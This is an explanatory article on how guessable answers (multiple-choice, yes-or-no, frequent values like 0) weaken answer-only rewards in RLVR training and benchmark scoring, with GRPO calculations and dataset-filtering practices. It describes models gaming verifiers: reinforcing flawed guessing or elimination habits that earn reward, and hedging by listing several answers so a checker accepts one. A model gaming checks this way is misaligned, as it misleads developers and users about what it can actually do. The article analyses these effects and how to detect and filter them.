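# Guessable answers: how the size of the answer space weakens answer-only checking in AI training and testing

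## How answer-only checking works and where guessing enters

Outcome verification means judging a response only by whether its final answer or result passes a check, not by the reasoning that led to it. A machine that scores bubble sheets works this way. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use outcome verification both to test a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and to train the model. The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard way to train language models on reasoning tasks.

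Much of the appeal of answer-only checking is that it takes few resources. A program can easily compare an answer with a key, whereas judging a page of working takes an expert or another model, and either may get it wrong. But bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer, and this happens more often when there are fewer answers to choose from. Random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, and on any single question, a check that looks only at the answer cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an expert's answer. Lucky guesses inflate benchmark scores, and in training, the model may learn from a lucky response as though it were a good one.

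### One question through the training loop

Suppose the training set contains this question: "A shop raises the price of a 200-dollar coat by 20 per cent, then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. What does the coat cost now?" The answer key gives 192, because the price rises to 240 and then falls by 48, a fifth of 240.

The model writes several complete responses to the question, say sixteen. Each response, including its reasoning and answer, is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether a response earns a reward, then extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on open language models that introduced the name RLVR, describes the rule in its simplest form, with a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.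 The training algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded rollouts more likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

Answer-only checking leaves the working unassessed, and that can be deliberate. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The accuracy reward depended only on the answer, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", because the researchers suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Blind guessing explains almost none of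 that rise, since every answer on the exam is a whole number from 0 to 999. Answer-only checking therefore has a good record where answers are hard to guess.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and scales the difference by how much the rewards in the group vary. The result, called the advantage, weights the rollout's influence on the model's update. Rollouts that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If all sixteen rollouts are right, or all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When only the final answer earns a reward, the same advantage applies to the whole rollout, so a faulty step is reinforced as much as the correct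 answer that follows it.

A benchmark uses only the first half of this loop. The model answers, a program compares the answer with the key, and the share of matches becomes the score. Guo and colleagues reported 71.5 per cent for the finished DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. This is a pass@1 score, the probability that a single sampled response has the right final answer. Guessing is more likely to succeed here, because a blind pick among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model that knew 62 per cent of the answers and picked blindly on the rest would score 71.5 per cent on average. Real models don't divide so neatly into knowing and blind picking, but the gap gives a sense of how much a four-option format can add.

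### The same question with and without options

Suppose the coat question now has four options: (A) 150, (B) 192, (C) 240, (D) 288. A careless solver reasons that a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent cut cancel out, so the coat still costs 200 dollars. Since 200 is not an option, the solver picks the nearest one, B, and the verifier gives it full reward.

Without the answer options, the same working ends in 200, which doesn't match the key, so the verifier gives no reward. The error is the same in both versions, but training encourages it only when the options are present.

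The difference lies in the answer space, which is the set of answers a solver could plausibly give, with the probability of each being right. The multiple-choice version has four possible answers. In the open-answer version, where the solver must produce the answer, any sensible price is possible, though some are much likelier than others. An open-answer question can also have a tiny answer space, for example if the answer has to be yes or no. The guess rate is the probability of giving the right answer without sound reasoning. It is one in four for a solver who picks a letter blindly. For the careless solver who takes the nearest option, it is one with the options and zero without them. The guess rate therefore depends on who is guessing, and counting the options gives only a rough idea of it.

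The careless solver's reward for B is a spurious reward, meaning a reward for a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning. The wrong options, here 150, 240 and 288, are called distractors, and these three are poor ones. If 200 replaced 150, the careless solver would choose it and earn nothing, although a blind pick among the four options would still succeed a quarter of the time.

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the DeepSeek team) bases its analysis on this distinction. It splits the chance that flawed reasoning lands on the right option into two parts. The first is the chance of picking that option at random, which shrinks as the number of options grows. The second is a systematic lean towards the right option because the distractors are too weak, and adding more weak distractors does little to reduce this lean.

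They also measured how often spurious rewards occur. A language model judged the reasoning and the answer in each response sampled from two fairly small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and humans verified the judgements. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the rate of spurious rewards was 24.1 per cent when questions had two options and 9.5 per cent when they had ten. On medical exam questions, stronger distractors reduced the rate from 26 to 11 per cent. The samples were modest, at 400 and 200 annotated pairs of responses. Going from two options to ten cuts the success of blind picking by a factor of five, but the measured rate on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of only about two and a half. Part of the difference may arise because ten-option questions are harder and the models reason worse on them. Eliminating weak options before guessing would produce the same pattern.

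Suppose the model cannot solve a four-option question and picks a letter at random in all sixteen rollouts. Wang and colleagues calculate that four will be right on average. GRPO treats those four exactly as it would treat four careful derivations, and makes the model more likely to produce whatever they happened to contain.

The training signal is better when the model can sometimes solve the question. Suppose four rollouts reason soundly and twelve guess blindly. About seven then earn a reward, three of them by luck. The update makes the nine unrewarded guesses less likely, so on balance it still favours sound reasoning. Whether guessing only adds noise to the training signal or teaches the model to guess therefore depends on how often sound reasoning appears in the group and how far above blind chance the flawed reasoning scores. This matters in practice because multiple-choice questions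 from professional exams are plentiful and come with answer keys. Guo and colleagues describe researchers as divided on whether to use them in RLVR at all.

### Wrong keys and checkers that misread

Two other faults can corrupt the reward, and people easily confuse them with guessing. The answer key may be wrong, so if it listed 200 for the coat, the careless rollouts would earn the reward and the sound ones would lose it. Even with a correct key, the checker may misread a correct answer, for example by rejecting "192.00" because the key lists "192".

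Verifier errors are not rare, according to a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*. In HumanEval, a well-known programming test, 11 per cent of the reference solutions are wrong. An audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected found that 38.5 per cent were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the key. Rule-based mathematics checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers, and the answers they accept are correct at least 99 per cent of the time. There are exceptions, such as a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

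Guesses can still earn the reward after both faults are fixed. Even if the coat question has a correct key and a flawless checker, the careless solver who chose B is rewarded, because B is the right answer. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. A developer who only wants right answers to these particular questions has no reason to object. Most developers, though, care about the working because they want the model to do well on questions it hasn't seen, which may not come with answer options.

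### Spurious programs and an early warning

The problem is older than RLVR. Semantic parsing is the task of turning a sentence into a program that a computer can run, such as a database query. Writing the correct program for every training sentence takes someone who knows the programming language, so from about 2010 researchers trained parsers on the program's output alone, which non-experts can supply. The drawback is that a program can happen to produce the correct output without carrying the correct meaning. *Toward Code Generation*, a 2021 survey, calls such programs "spurious logical forms".

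A wrong program is especially likely to return the right answer when the only possible answers are true and false. In the Cornell Natural Language for Visual Reasoning dataset (NLVR), a sentence describes a picture of coloured shapes in boxes, and the program must determine whether the sentence is true. One sentence reads "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall." The right program looks for an item that is small, yellow and clear of the walls, but a program that looks for anything yellow will also return "true" wherever the sentence is true. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) gives an example in which four candidate programs all return "true" for a sentence, though only one matches the sentence's meaning. Other datasets have more possible answers, so a wrong program is less likely to return the right one by accident. *Weakly Supervised Semantic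 Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) contrasts NLVR with WikiTableQuestions, where the output can be the contents of a table cell or a value computed from several cells.

Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, found a way to make the outputs harder to hit by accident. Each NLVR sentence comes with four pictures, so they rewarded a program only if it was right about all four. For a program that returns "true" or "false" at random, this lowers the chance of a reward from 1 in 2 to 1 in 16. (A near miss such as the search for anything yellow will often do better than 1 in 16, since it agrees with the right program on many pictures.)

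Their full system judged 85.7 per cent of the development examples correctly and was right on all four pictures for 67.4 per cent of the sentences. When they went back to rewarding each picture separately, and changed nothing else, the figures fell to 58.2 and 11.2 per cent. Answering "true" every time would have judged 55.3 per cent of the examples correctly, so with a guess rate of one half, learning from outputs almost completely failed.

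The stricter check was not enough by itself, since it helps little when a parser almost never produces the right program. Without two further aids, a parser trained from scratch reached only 53.2 per cent. One aid was preliminary training on sentences paired with correct programs, which the researchers generated from 106 hand-annotated patterns. The other was a store of program patterns that had already worked for similar sentences.

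The same difficulty arises in training language models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a rationale, a few lines of reasoning, before each answer. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. For questions the model got wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for a rationale that leads to it. *Tulu 3* cites *STaR* and describes RLVR as a simplified form of such methods.

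On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options, the method reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for the same model trained to give answers directly. But Zelikman and colleagues noted that random guessing gets about 20 per cent of these questions right, and simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30 per cent. In one example they collected, a squirrel runs up to its home and the question asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". This rationale passes the rule for keeping rationales because the answer is right, even though the observation about squirrels, while true, has nothing to do with it.

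Their conclusion lists this as a limitation: settings with "a high level of chance performance", such as yes-or-no decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they left open how to filter out the bad reasoning. They didn't count the poor rationales, and the gain on CommonsenseQA shows that a model can improve while learning from some of them. But when they made the model's responses more random, hoping to collect more correct answers to train on, they also got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. The damage was clearest in the addition of long numbers, a task with a large answer space, where the model's written working became meaningless and its progress stalled.

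## What probability theory predicts

A short calculation shows how much of a model's reward can come from guessing. Wang and colleagues split the chance of a right answer according to how the model got there. Let p_r be the probability that the model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning, and let p_g be the guess rate, which applies whenever it doesn't. Then:

success = p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

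The second term is the contribution of guessing. Dividing it by the total gives the share of rewarded rollouts that contain flawed reasoning:

flawed share = (1 − p_r) × p_g ÷ [p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g]

Suppose a model reasons soundly on a four-option question one time in ten and otherwise picks a letter at random. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 are sound and 900 are guesses, and about 225 of the guesses are right. The verifier rewards about 325 rollouts, and about 69 per cent of those are lucky guesses. The table repeats the calculation for uniform guessing, where each of k possible answers is equally likely and p_g is 1/k.

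| Chance of sound reasoning (p_r) | 2 answers | 4 answers | 10 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 96% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 69% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |

The difficulty of the question matters as much as the number of possible answers, k. Lucky and sound rollouts are equally common among the rewarded ones when p_r, the probability that the model reasons soundly, is 1/(k + 1), which is 20 per cent for four options and 9 per cent for ten. If p_r is lower, most of the reward goes to guesses. A large answer space greatly reduces the share of lucky rewards, but even with 1,000 possible answers, about one reward in eleven is lucky if the model reasons soundly only 1 per cent of the time.

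The table assumes that every failed attempt at reasoning has the same chance of reaching the right answer, and that this chance is exactly 1/k. Both assumptions make the verifier look more reliable than it is. A solver's guess rate is higher than 1/k if it can rule out an implausible option or knows which answers tend to be right.

### The best single guess

Suppose half the answers in a training set of counting problems are 0, because the writer included many impossible cases, and the other half are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024. A solver that guesses uniformly among the 1,025 possible answers is right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but one that always answers 0 is right half the time.

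Min-entropy measures this weakness. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best single guess is correct. Here that probability is 1/2, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. By this measure, the counting problems are as easy to guess as yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of unpredictability, is misleading here because it averages over all possible answers. Suppose the answer is 0 half the time and otherwise one of 1,024 equally likely values. The answer 0 carries 1 bit of surprise, and each of the others, with a probability of 1/2,048, carries 11 bits, so the average is 6 bits. Sixty-four equally likely answers would also have a Shannon entropy of 6 bits, but the best guess would succeed only one time in 64. Guessing 0 in this example succeeds half the time, which is 32 times as often. The rare answers raise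 the average without making 0 any less likely to be correct.

Min-entropy describes the best possible guesser, which a model may not be. Suppose a model has learned how common each answer is and guesses in those proportions, producing 0 half the time and each other number very rarely. Its guess matches the key about 25 per cent of the time, because the guess and the key are each 0 half the time and rarely match on any other number. The guess rate on the same set of problems can therefore be 0.1, 25 or 50 per cent, depending on how the model guesses, and training can change how it guesses.

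The wording of a question also narrows the choice. A question that begins "How many real roots" has only a few plausible answers, even if the dataset contains thousands of different answers. The relevant min-entropy is what remains after the solver has used whatever clues it can without solving the problem.

### Corrected scores and repeated tries

The formula for success also works in reverse. If every guess is uniform, a test score reveals how often the model reasoned its way to the answer:

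corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Blind guessing scores 0 on this scale and a perfect performance scores 1. The correction is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. For example, raw scores of 75 per cent with two options, 62.5 per cent with four and 55 per cent with ten all correct to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues used the correction to estimate what share of a small model's right answers were lucky before any reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the estimate was 53.4 per cent on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options. It was 30.1 per cent on the mathematics questions in MMLU and 22.8 per cent on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, both with four options. They calculated these figures from the model's accuracy and the formula alone, without reading its reasoning.

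They also depend on the assumption of uniform guessing. A solver that cannot answer any question on a four-option test but can always rule out two wrong options scores 50 per cent on average, and the corrected score implies that it solved a third of the questions. The formula also subtracts only the average amount of luck. On a test of 100 four-option questions, blind guessing gets 25 right on average, but scores of 21 or 29 are common.

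Repeated tries make guessing much more powerful. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of t independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. For 1,024 uniform guesses among 1,000 answers, this comes to about 64 per cent. With four options, 16 guesses are enough for 99 per cent. Researchers who report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses has the right final answer, are therefore measuring guessing as well as ability when k is large. (The k in pass@k counts tries, whereas elsewhere in this section it counts possible answers.)

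In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values in the test set. With 8,192 tries per problem, the model's pass@k was 100 per cent. A uniform guesser who knew the 30 values would have a 97 per cent chance of guessing the right answer to each problem at least once in only 100 tries. Researchers had often read such high scores as evidence that a model could already solve the problems before RLVR.

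Dragoi and colleagues instead count the share of problems on which at least a fixed proportion of responses are right. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training examples, the original model was right at least a fifth of the time on 14.9 per cent of problems, but at least four-fifths of the time on only 1.1 per cent. After GRPO training, these figures rose to 22.7 and 12.0 per cent. A high threshold excludes problems solved only by lucky guesses, but also those the model solves soundly but rarely. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a self-training method, takes the simpler precaution of leaving purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison.

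### How GRPO weights a rare success

In training, the number of lucky rewards is only part of the story, because GRPO does not give every rewarded rollout the same weight. Take a group of G rollouts in which n+ are right and n− are wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is n+/G. The standard deviation works out as √(n+ × n−)/G. The advantage of a right rollout is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

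(1 − n+/G) ÷ [√(n+ × n−)/G] = √(n−/n+)

By the same steps, a wrong rollout has an advantage of −√(n+/n−). In a group of sixteen rollouts, each right one has an advantage of 1 if eight are right, but √15, or about 3.87, if it is the only right one.

Giving extra weight to a rare success makes sense when the answer is hard to guess. A single success in sixteen is then probably a rare piece of good reasoning, and the model should learn as much as it can from it. Wang and colleagues accept this for open-answer mathematics, where they take p_g to be close to zero, but they object when the answer space is small. On a four-option question, blind guessing produces four right answers in sixteen on average, so a group with only one right answer has done worse than chance. GRPO still gives that one rollout almost four times the weight it would have in an evenly split group. Wang and colleagues call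 the part of the weight that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage". GRPO's clipping rule limits how far an update can move the model, but it acts on the change in a response's probability and does not change the advantage.

The argument is right about the individual rollout, but 3.87 overstates the typical effect. Sixteen blind guesses among four options produce exactly one success only about 5 per cent of the time. They usually produce around four, each with a weight of √3, or 1.73. The combined weight of all the right rollouts in a group is √(n+ × n−), which is 3.87 for a single success and 8 for an even split. A question with one lucky answer therefore gives that response a large weight, but the combined weight is smaller than for a question the model gets right half the time.

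A larger answer space helps mainly because sixteen guesses are less likely to include a correct one, and the model learns nothing from a group without a correct answer. Blind guessing produces at least one correct answer in 99 per cent of groups with four options, 81 per cent with ten and 1.6 per cent with 1,000. More options do not weaken the training signal from a group that does contain a lucky guess, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every mixed group the same typical size, regardless of the number of options.

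### Is the model doing better than chance?

One success in sixteen rollouts is weaker evidence that a model can solve a four-option question than an open-answer one. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, formalize this by calling a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it is above 1/k, where k is the number of answer options. The true rate can't be observed directly, but the rollouts provide evidence about it.

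The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before any rollout. After G rollouts, n+ right and n− wrong, the updated belief about the success rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + n+ and 1 + n−. Its curve peaks at the observed success rate and narrows as rollouts accumulate. The question's solvability is the posterior probability that the model beats chance, which is the area under the curve to the right of 1/k.

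The next table applies the formula to a group of sixteen rollouts with one success. GRPO gives the successful rollout a weight of 3.87 in every row.

| Possible answers | Chance that 16 blind guesses include a hit | Solvability after 1 success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 81% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | over 99.9% |

With four options, solvability rises from 5 per cent after one success in sixteen attempts to 57 per cent after four and 99 per cent after eight. Blind guessing would produce four successes on average, but the formula still puts solvability slightly above 50 per cent at that point because the uniform prior places three-quarters of its weight on success rates above 25 per cent.

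Schumann and Riezler compared the predictions with the reasoning of two Llama 3 models on AQuA. They sampled 32 responses to each question and had a language model judge the reasoning. The share of questions with at least one soundly reasoned response closely followed the solvability curve. They also fine-tuned the older Llama 2 7B on correct responses to questions of varying difficulty. Questions the model almost never got right helped less than moderately difficult ones, and questions it nearly always got right also helped little. They describe this pattern as the product of solvability and the share of wrong answers, which measures how much the model still has to learn. For four options and sixteen rollouts, this product is highest at six successes, whereas GRPO's weight on each correct rollout is highest at one success.

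Solvability measures whether the model beats 1/k, but a model can do that without reasoning soundly. The careless solver of the coat question, who always picked the option nearest to 200, got the right answer every time and would earn a solvability close to 100 per cent. Solvability can also be too low, because a tempting distractor can push a model below chance on a question that it sometimes solves properly.

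### Why the reward can still favour sound reasoning

The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning is less alarming on hard questions than it looks, because it leaves out the guesses that fail, which training makes less likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) base a theorem on this point in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

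Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. If a fraction p_c of the rollouts reason soundly, the average reward is p_c × α + (1 − p_c) × β. Subtracting this average from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the average advantage of each kind of rollout:

sound reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p_c(α − β)/σ

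If α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, so on average GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely, even though the verifier checks only the answer.

In the four-option example, training reduces guessing even though guesses receive 69 per cent of the rewards, as the first table shows. One rollout in ten reasons soundly and always gets the right answer, while the other nine guess. In a large group, every right rollout has an advantage of 1.44, whether it reasoned or guessed, and every wrong one has an advantage of −0.69. Sound rollouts therefore average 1.44, while guesses average −0.16 because they are right only a quarter of the time.

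If sound reasoning always gives the right answer (α = 1) and flawed reasoning amounts to a random guess among k equally likely options (β = 1/k), then α − β = 1 − 1/k. Lucky guesses reduce this gap, but it stays above zero whenever there are at least two options. It is 0.5 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The group must be large enough for its average and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, which is a stretch for sixteen rollouts and worse for eight. And sound reasoning must have the higher success rate. Wen and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that models learn strong logical habits from the huge amounts of text they read before RLVR. They also expect α to rise and β to fall during training, so that the gap widens. The theorem itself does not prove this, and it is the weakest step in the argument.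 (They also tested the conclusion by having another model judge the reasoning.)

### Guessing as a noisy reward

The gap α − β is a special case of a quantity from the study of unreliable verifiers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask what happens when a verifier sometimes rewards bad responses (false positives) and sometimes rejects good ones (false negatives). They summarise its quality in a single signal factor:

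J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that rewards at random has a J of 0. If "good" means soundly reasoned, every lucky answer is a false positive. The false-positive rate is then β and the false-negative rate is 1 − α, so J equals α − β. If "good" means only that the answer is correct, the same verifier has a J of 1.

In the model of Rad and colleagues, the difference between the average advantages of good and bad responses is J/σ. The share of bad responses shrinks if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. When J is positive, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends, which they summarize as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

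Guessing slows learning most on hard questions, where the flawed share is also highest, because σ changes along with J. On a four-option question that the model reasons through soundly half the time, J/σ is about 77 per cent of what it would be without guessing. When the model does so one time in ten, the figure is 48 per cent. Gupta and Joshi note that, in general, J alone gives the exact loss of signal only for methods that subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

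The "rate, not fate" result depends on some strong assumptions. Rad and colleagues treat the responses to a question as a small number of recurring approaches, and they model the average course of training rather than the jumps that a finite group of responses produces. Small groups add random drift, which can push an individual update the wrong way. Sound reasoning must also appear at least occasionally, because the method can only make existing approaches more common. If the model never reasons soundly about a question, training can only reward lucky answers. Finally, their basic model assumes that a verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the response is good or bad. Blind guessing fits this assumption, but guessing doesn't fit it when one way of guessing works better than others.

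### Luck and learnable habits

If the correct answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and no rule for picking letters, such as always choosing C, changes that rate. Training may reinforce a lucky C on one question, but it will penalize the same choice on three others on average, so it can't make blind guesses more accurate.

Other ways of guessing can be learned. A model can learn to discard options that look out of place, to pick the option nearest to a rough estimate, or to answer 0 when a counting problem looks hard. Guo and colleagues put their split between blind picking and a systematic lean into a formula for β, the success rate of flawed reasoning:

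β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, and λ is the share of flawed rollouts that pick at random. The remaining share, 1 − λ, follows a systematic preference, which favors the right option with probability s. Stronger distractors lower s.

Suppose 40 per cent of the flawed rollouts pick blindly and the rest follow a habit that works 80 per cent of the time. With four options, β is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 58 per cent. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers β only to 52 per cent if the habit works as well as before. Keeping four options but reducing s from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers it to 34 per cent. This is why Guo and colleagues then tested stronger distractors as well as more of them. The formula doesn't explain how models guess, and it treats λ and s as fixed, although both can change as the model learns.

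*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for verifier errors in general. Random errors occur at a constant rate throughout training, but systematic errors depend on something in the response, so their rate can rise as the model learns to trigger them. In the counting problems, a model that initially answers 0 half the time has a guess rate of 25 per cent. If training teaches it to answer 0 whenever it is stuck, the guess rate rises to 50 per cent and the signal factor falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Min-entropy sets the maximum guess rate for a model that always guesses the same answer, but a model that uses clues in the question or the options can exceed it.

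Training can reinforce a learnable but flawed habit without contradicting the theorem of Wen and colleagues, because the theorem averages over all flawed reasoning. GRPO makes any approach more common if its success rate is above the group's average. Suppose 10 per cent of rollouts reason soundly and always succeed, 70 per cent pick blindly among four options, and 20 per cent eliminate weak options and succeed 60 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 39.5 per cent. Flawed reasoning as a whole succeeds only 33 per cent of the time, so its average advantage is negative, as the theorem requires. But elimination succeeds more often than the group's average, so training reinforces it along with sound reasoning.

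The later effect of training depends on how well the habit works. If sound reasoning keeps spreading, the group's average eventually passes 60 per cent and training starts to discourage elimination. This may take a long time, and a developer may stop training first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers a partial parallel from programming, where wrong programs that passed weak tests did not become more common in any of three model families, but persisted in two.

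A habit that always finds the right option is a harder case, because its β equals α, so the reward does not distinguish it from sound reasoning. If long derivations sometimes contain errors, the habit may succeed more often than sound reasoning, and training will then favour it. The analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts that when several approaches earn the same reward, GRPO concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. That approach would be elimination on a question where elimination always works and the model seldom reasons soundly.

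## How guessable real datasets are, and what their makers remove

MATH, a collection of about 12,000 competition problems for school students, is a standard training set for mathematical reasoning. Solvers must produce the answers themselves, so researchers usually treat its guess rate as close to zero. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting the answers to 7,399 MATH training problems by their written form and estimating how often a random answer of each form would be right.

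| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| One of a few listed options | 0.6% | 20% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Algebraic expression | 20.9% | 0 |
| Larger whole number | 16.3% | 0 |
| Pair, list or other form | 6.9% | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call a form "bounded" if its guess rate is at least 0.5 per cent, which is what a solver gets by choosing blindly among 200 answers. The first five rows qualify, and together they cover 55.95 per cent of the problems. MATH is less guessable than that figure suggests, because the threshold is so low. The average guess rate, weighted by each form's share of the problems, is only about 1.5 per cent, and most of that comes from the small whole numbers.

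Two of the five forms barely qualify, if at all. There are 201 whole numbers from −100 to 100, so a random guess is correct 0.498 per cent of the time, which reaches the threshold only after rounding. Wang and colleagues assume about 100 simple fractions with a numerator and denominator of up to 20, but there are 235 positive ones alone. Without these two forms, the bounded share falls to about 25 per cent.

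With a guess rate of 1.5 per cent, a model that reasons soundly one time in ten gets about 12 per cent of its rewards by luck. That share is about 30 per cent on the problems with small whole-number answers and 69 per cent on four-option questions.

In these estimates, every answer of a given form counts as equally common, but some answers are much more common than others. A program that always answered "2" would score 2.69 per cent. For a solver that ignores the question, that is a min-entropy of 5.2 bits, the same as if there were 37 equally likely answers.

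Wang and colleagues also report that sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers reaches 20.6 per cent. This figure is the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, so a solver would need to try all ten on each problem to reach it. It can't be the success rate of a single guess, because a random pick among the ten does no better on average than always giving the most common answer. One random pick would succeed about 2.06 per cent of the time. About half the problems have an answer among the hundred most common. Coverage matters in training, where a model gets several tries at each problem. If each of sixteen rollouts picked one of the ten answers at random, at least one would be right on about 17 per cent of the problems.

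In MATH, 69.2 per cent of problems at the easiest of the five levels have bounded answers, compared with 45.9 per cent at the hardest. Wang and colleagues infer that guessing distorts training most at the start, when the model succeeds mainly on easy problems. That is doubtful, because the model also reasons soundly most often on easy problems. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the easy problems and 5 per cent of the hard ones by sound reasoning, and correctly guesses 2 per cent of the remaining easy problems and 1 per cent of the remaining hard ones. Lucky guesses then account for about 1 per cent of its rewards on the easy problems and 16 per cent on the hard ones. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the guessing component in open-answer mathematics as measurable but small.

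### What developers filter out

Sorting answers by form misses questions that are guessable because of what they ask. For example, a question asking for the rank of a 3-by-3 matrix is open-ended, but the answer can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some developers try to catch these questions too.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the AI company Reflection trained its first open-weight model, gives the fullest list of filters. The team started with more than a million mathematics and science questions with answer keys. It removed yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and questions whose wording offers a short list of candidate answers. It also removed questions about quantities that can take only a few values, such as the rank of a matrix, and questions whose answers are unusually frequent across the pool, such as 0, 1 or π. The team also cut questions that a model could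 answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula, and questions that accidentally gave the answer away. Removing frequent answers raises the pool's min-entropy, and removing questions about quantities such as rank deals with clues in the question.

The team also limited most answers to 200 characters, partly to stop hedging, where a model gives several candidate answers to raise the chance that the checker accepts one. Its web-search training had a similar limit, and the model that judged those answers was instructed to reject hedged ones.

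Reflection says it filters out guessable questions because they can teach a model to guess in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The team writes that "the model degenerates to a guess-based policy" and that longer reasoning then brings no further gain. Its account of the filter doesn't include a comparison of training with and without it, or the number of questions removed.

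The rules are also hard to apply consistently. To make more training questions, Reflection rewrote posts from online science forums, turning requests for a derivation into questions with a short answer. Its example changes "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" into a question asking what that moment of inertia is. A model can answer the new question by reciting a textbook formula, and the filter is meant to exclude such questions.

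Developers can also find guessable questions by having a model guess. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, removed any question that small models, answering without reasoning, got right at least once in eight tries. They credit the method to the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5. Reflection also counts it against a task if the model can answer correctly without a chain of thought.

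This approach measures how well an actual model guesses, including any guessing habits it has picked up, and needs no list of suspicious question types. But eight tries reliably catch only the most guessable questions. If the model picks at random, the test removes about 90 per cent of four-option questions, 57 per cent of questions with ten equally likely answers, and 32 per cent of questions whose answer is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10. The test also removes easy questions that the model solves soundly without writing out steps, and questions whose answers it has memorised. It can miss questions that become guessable only when the model can write out steps, for instance by working through a few small cases and extrapolating.

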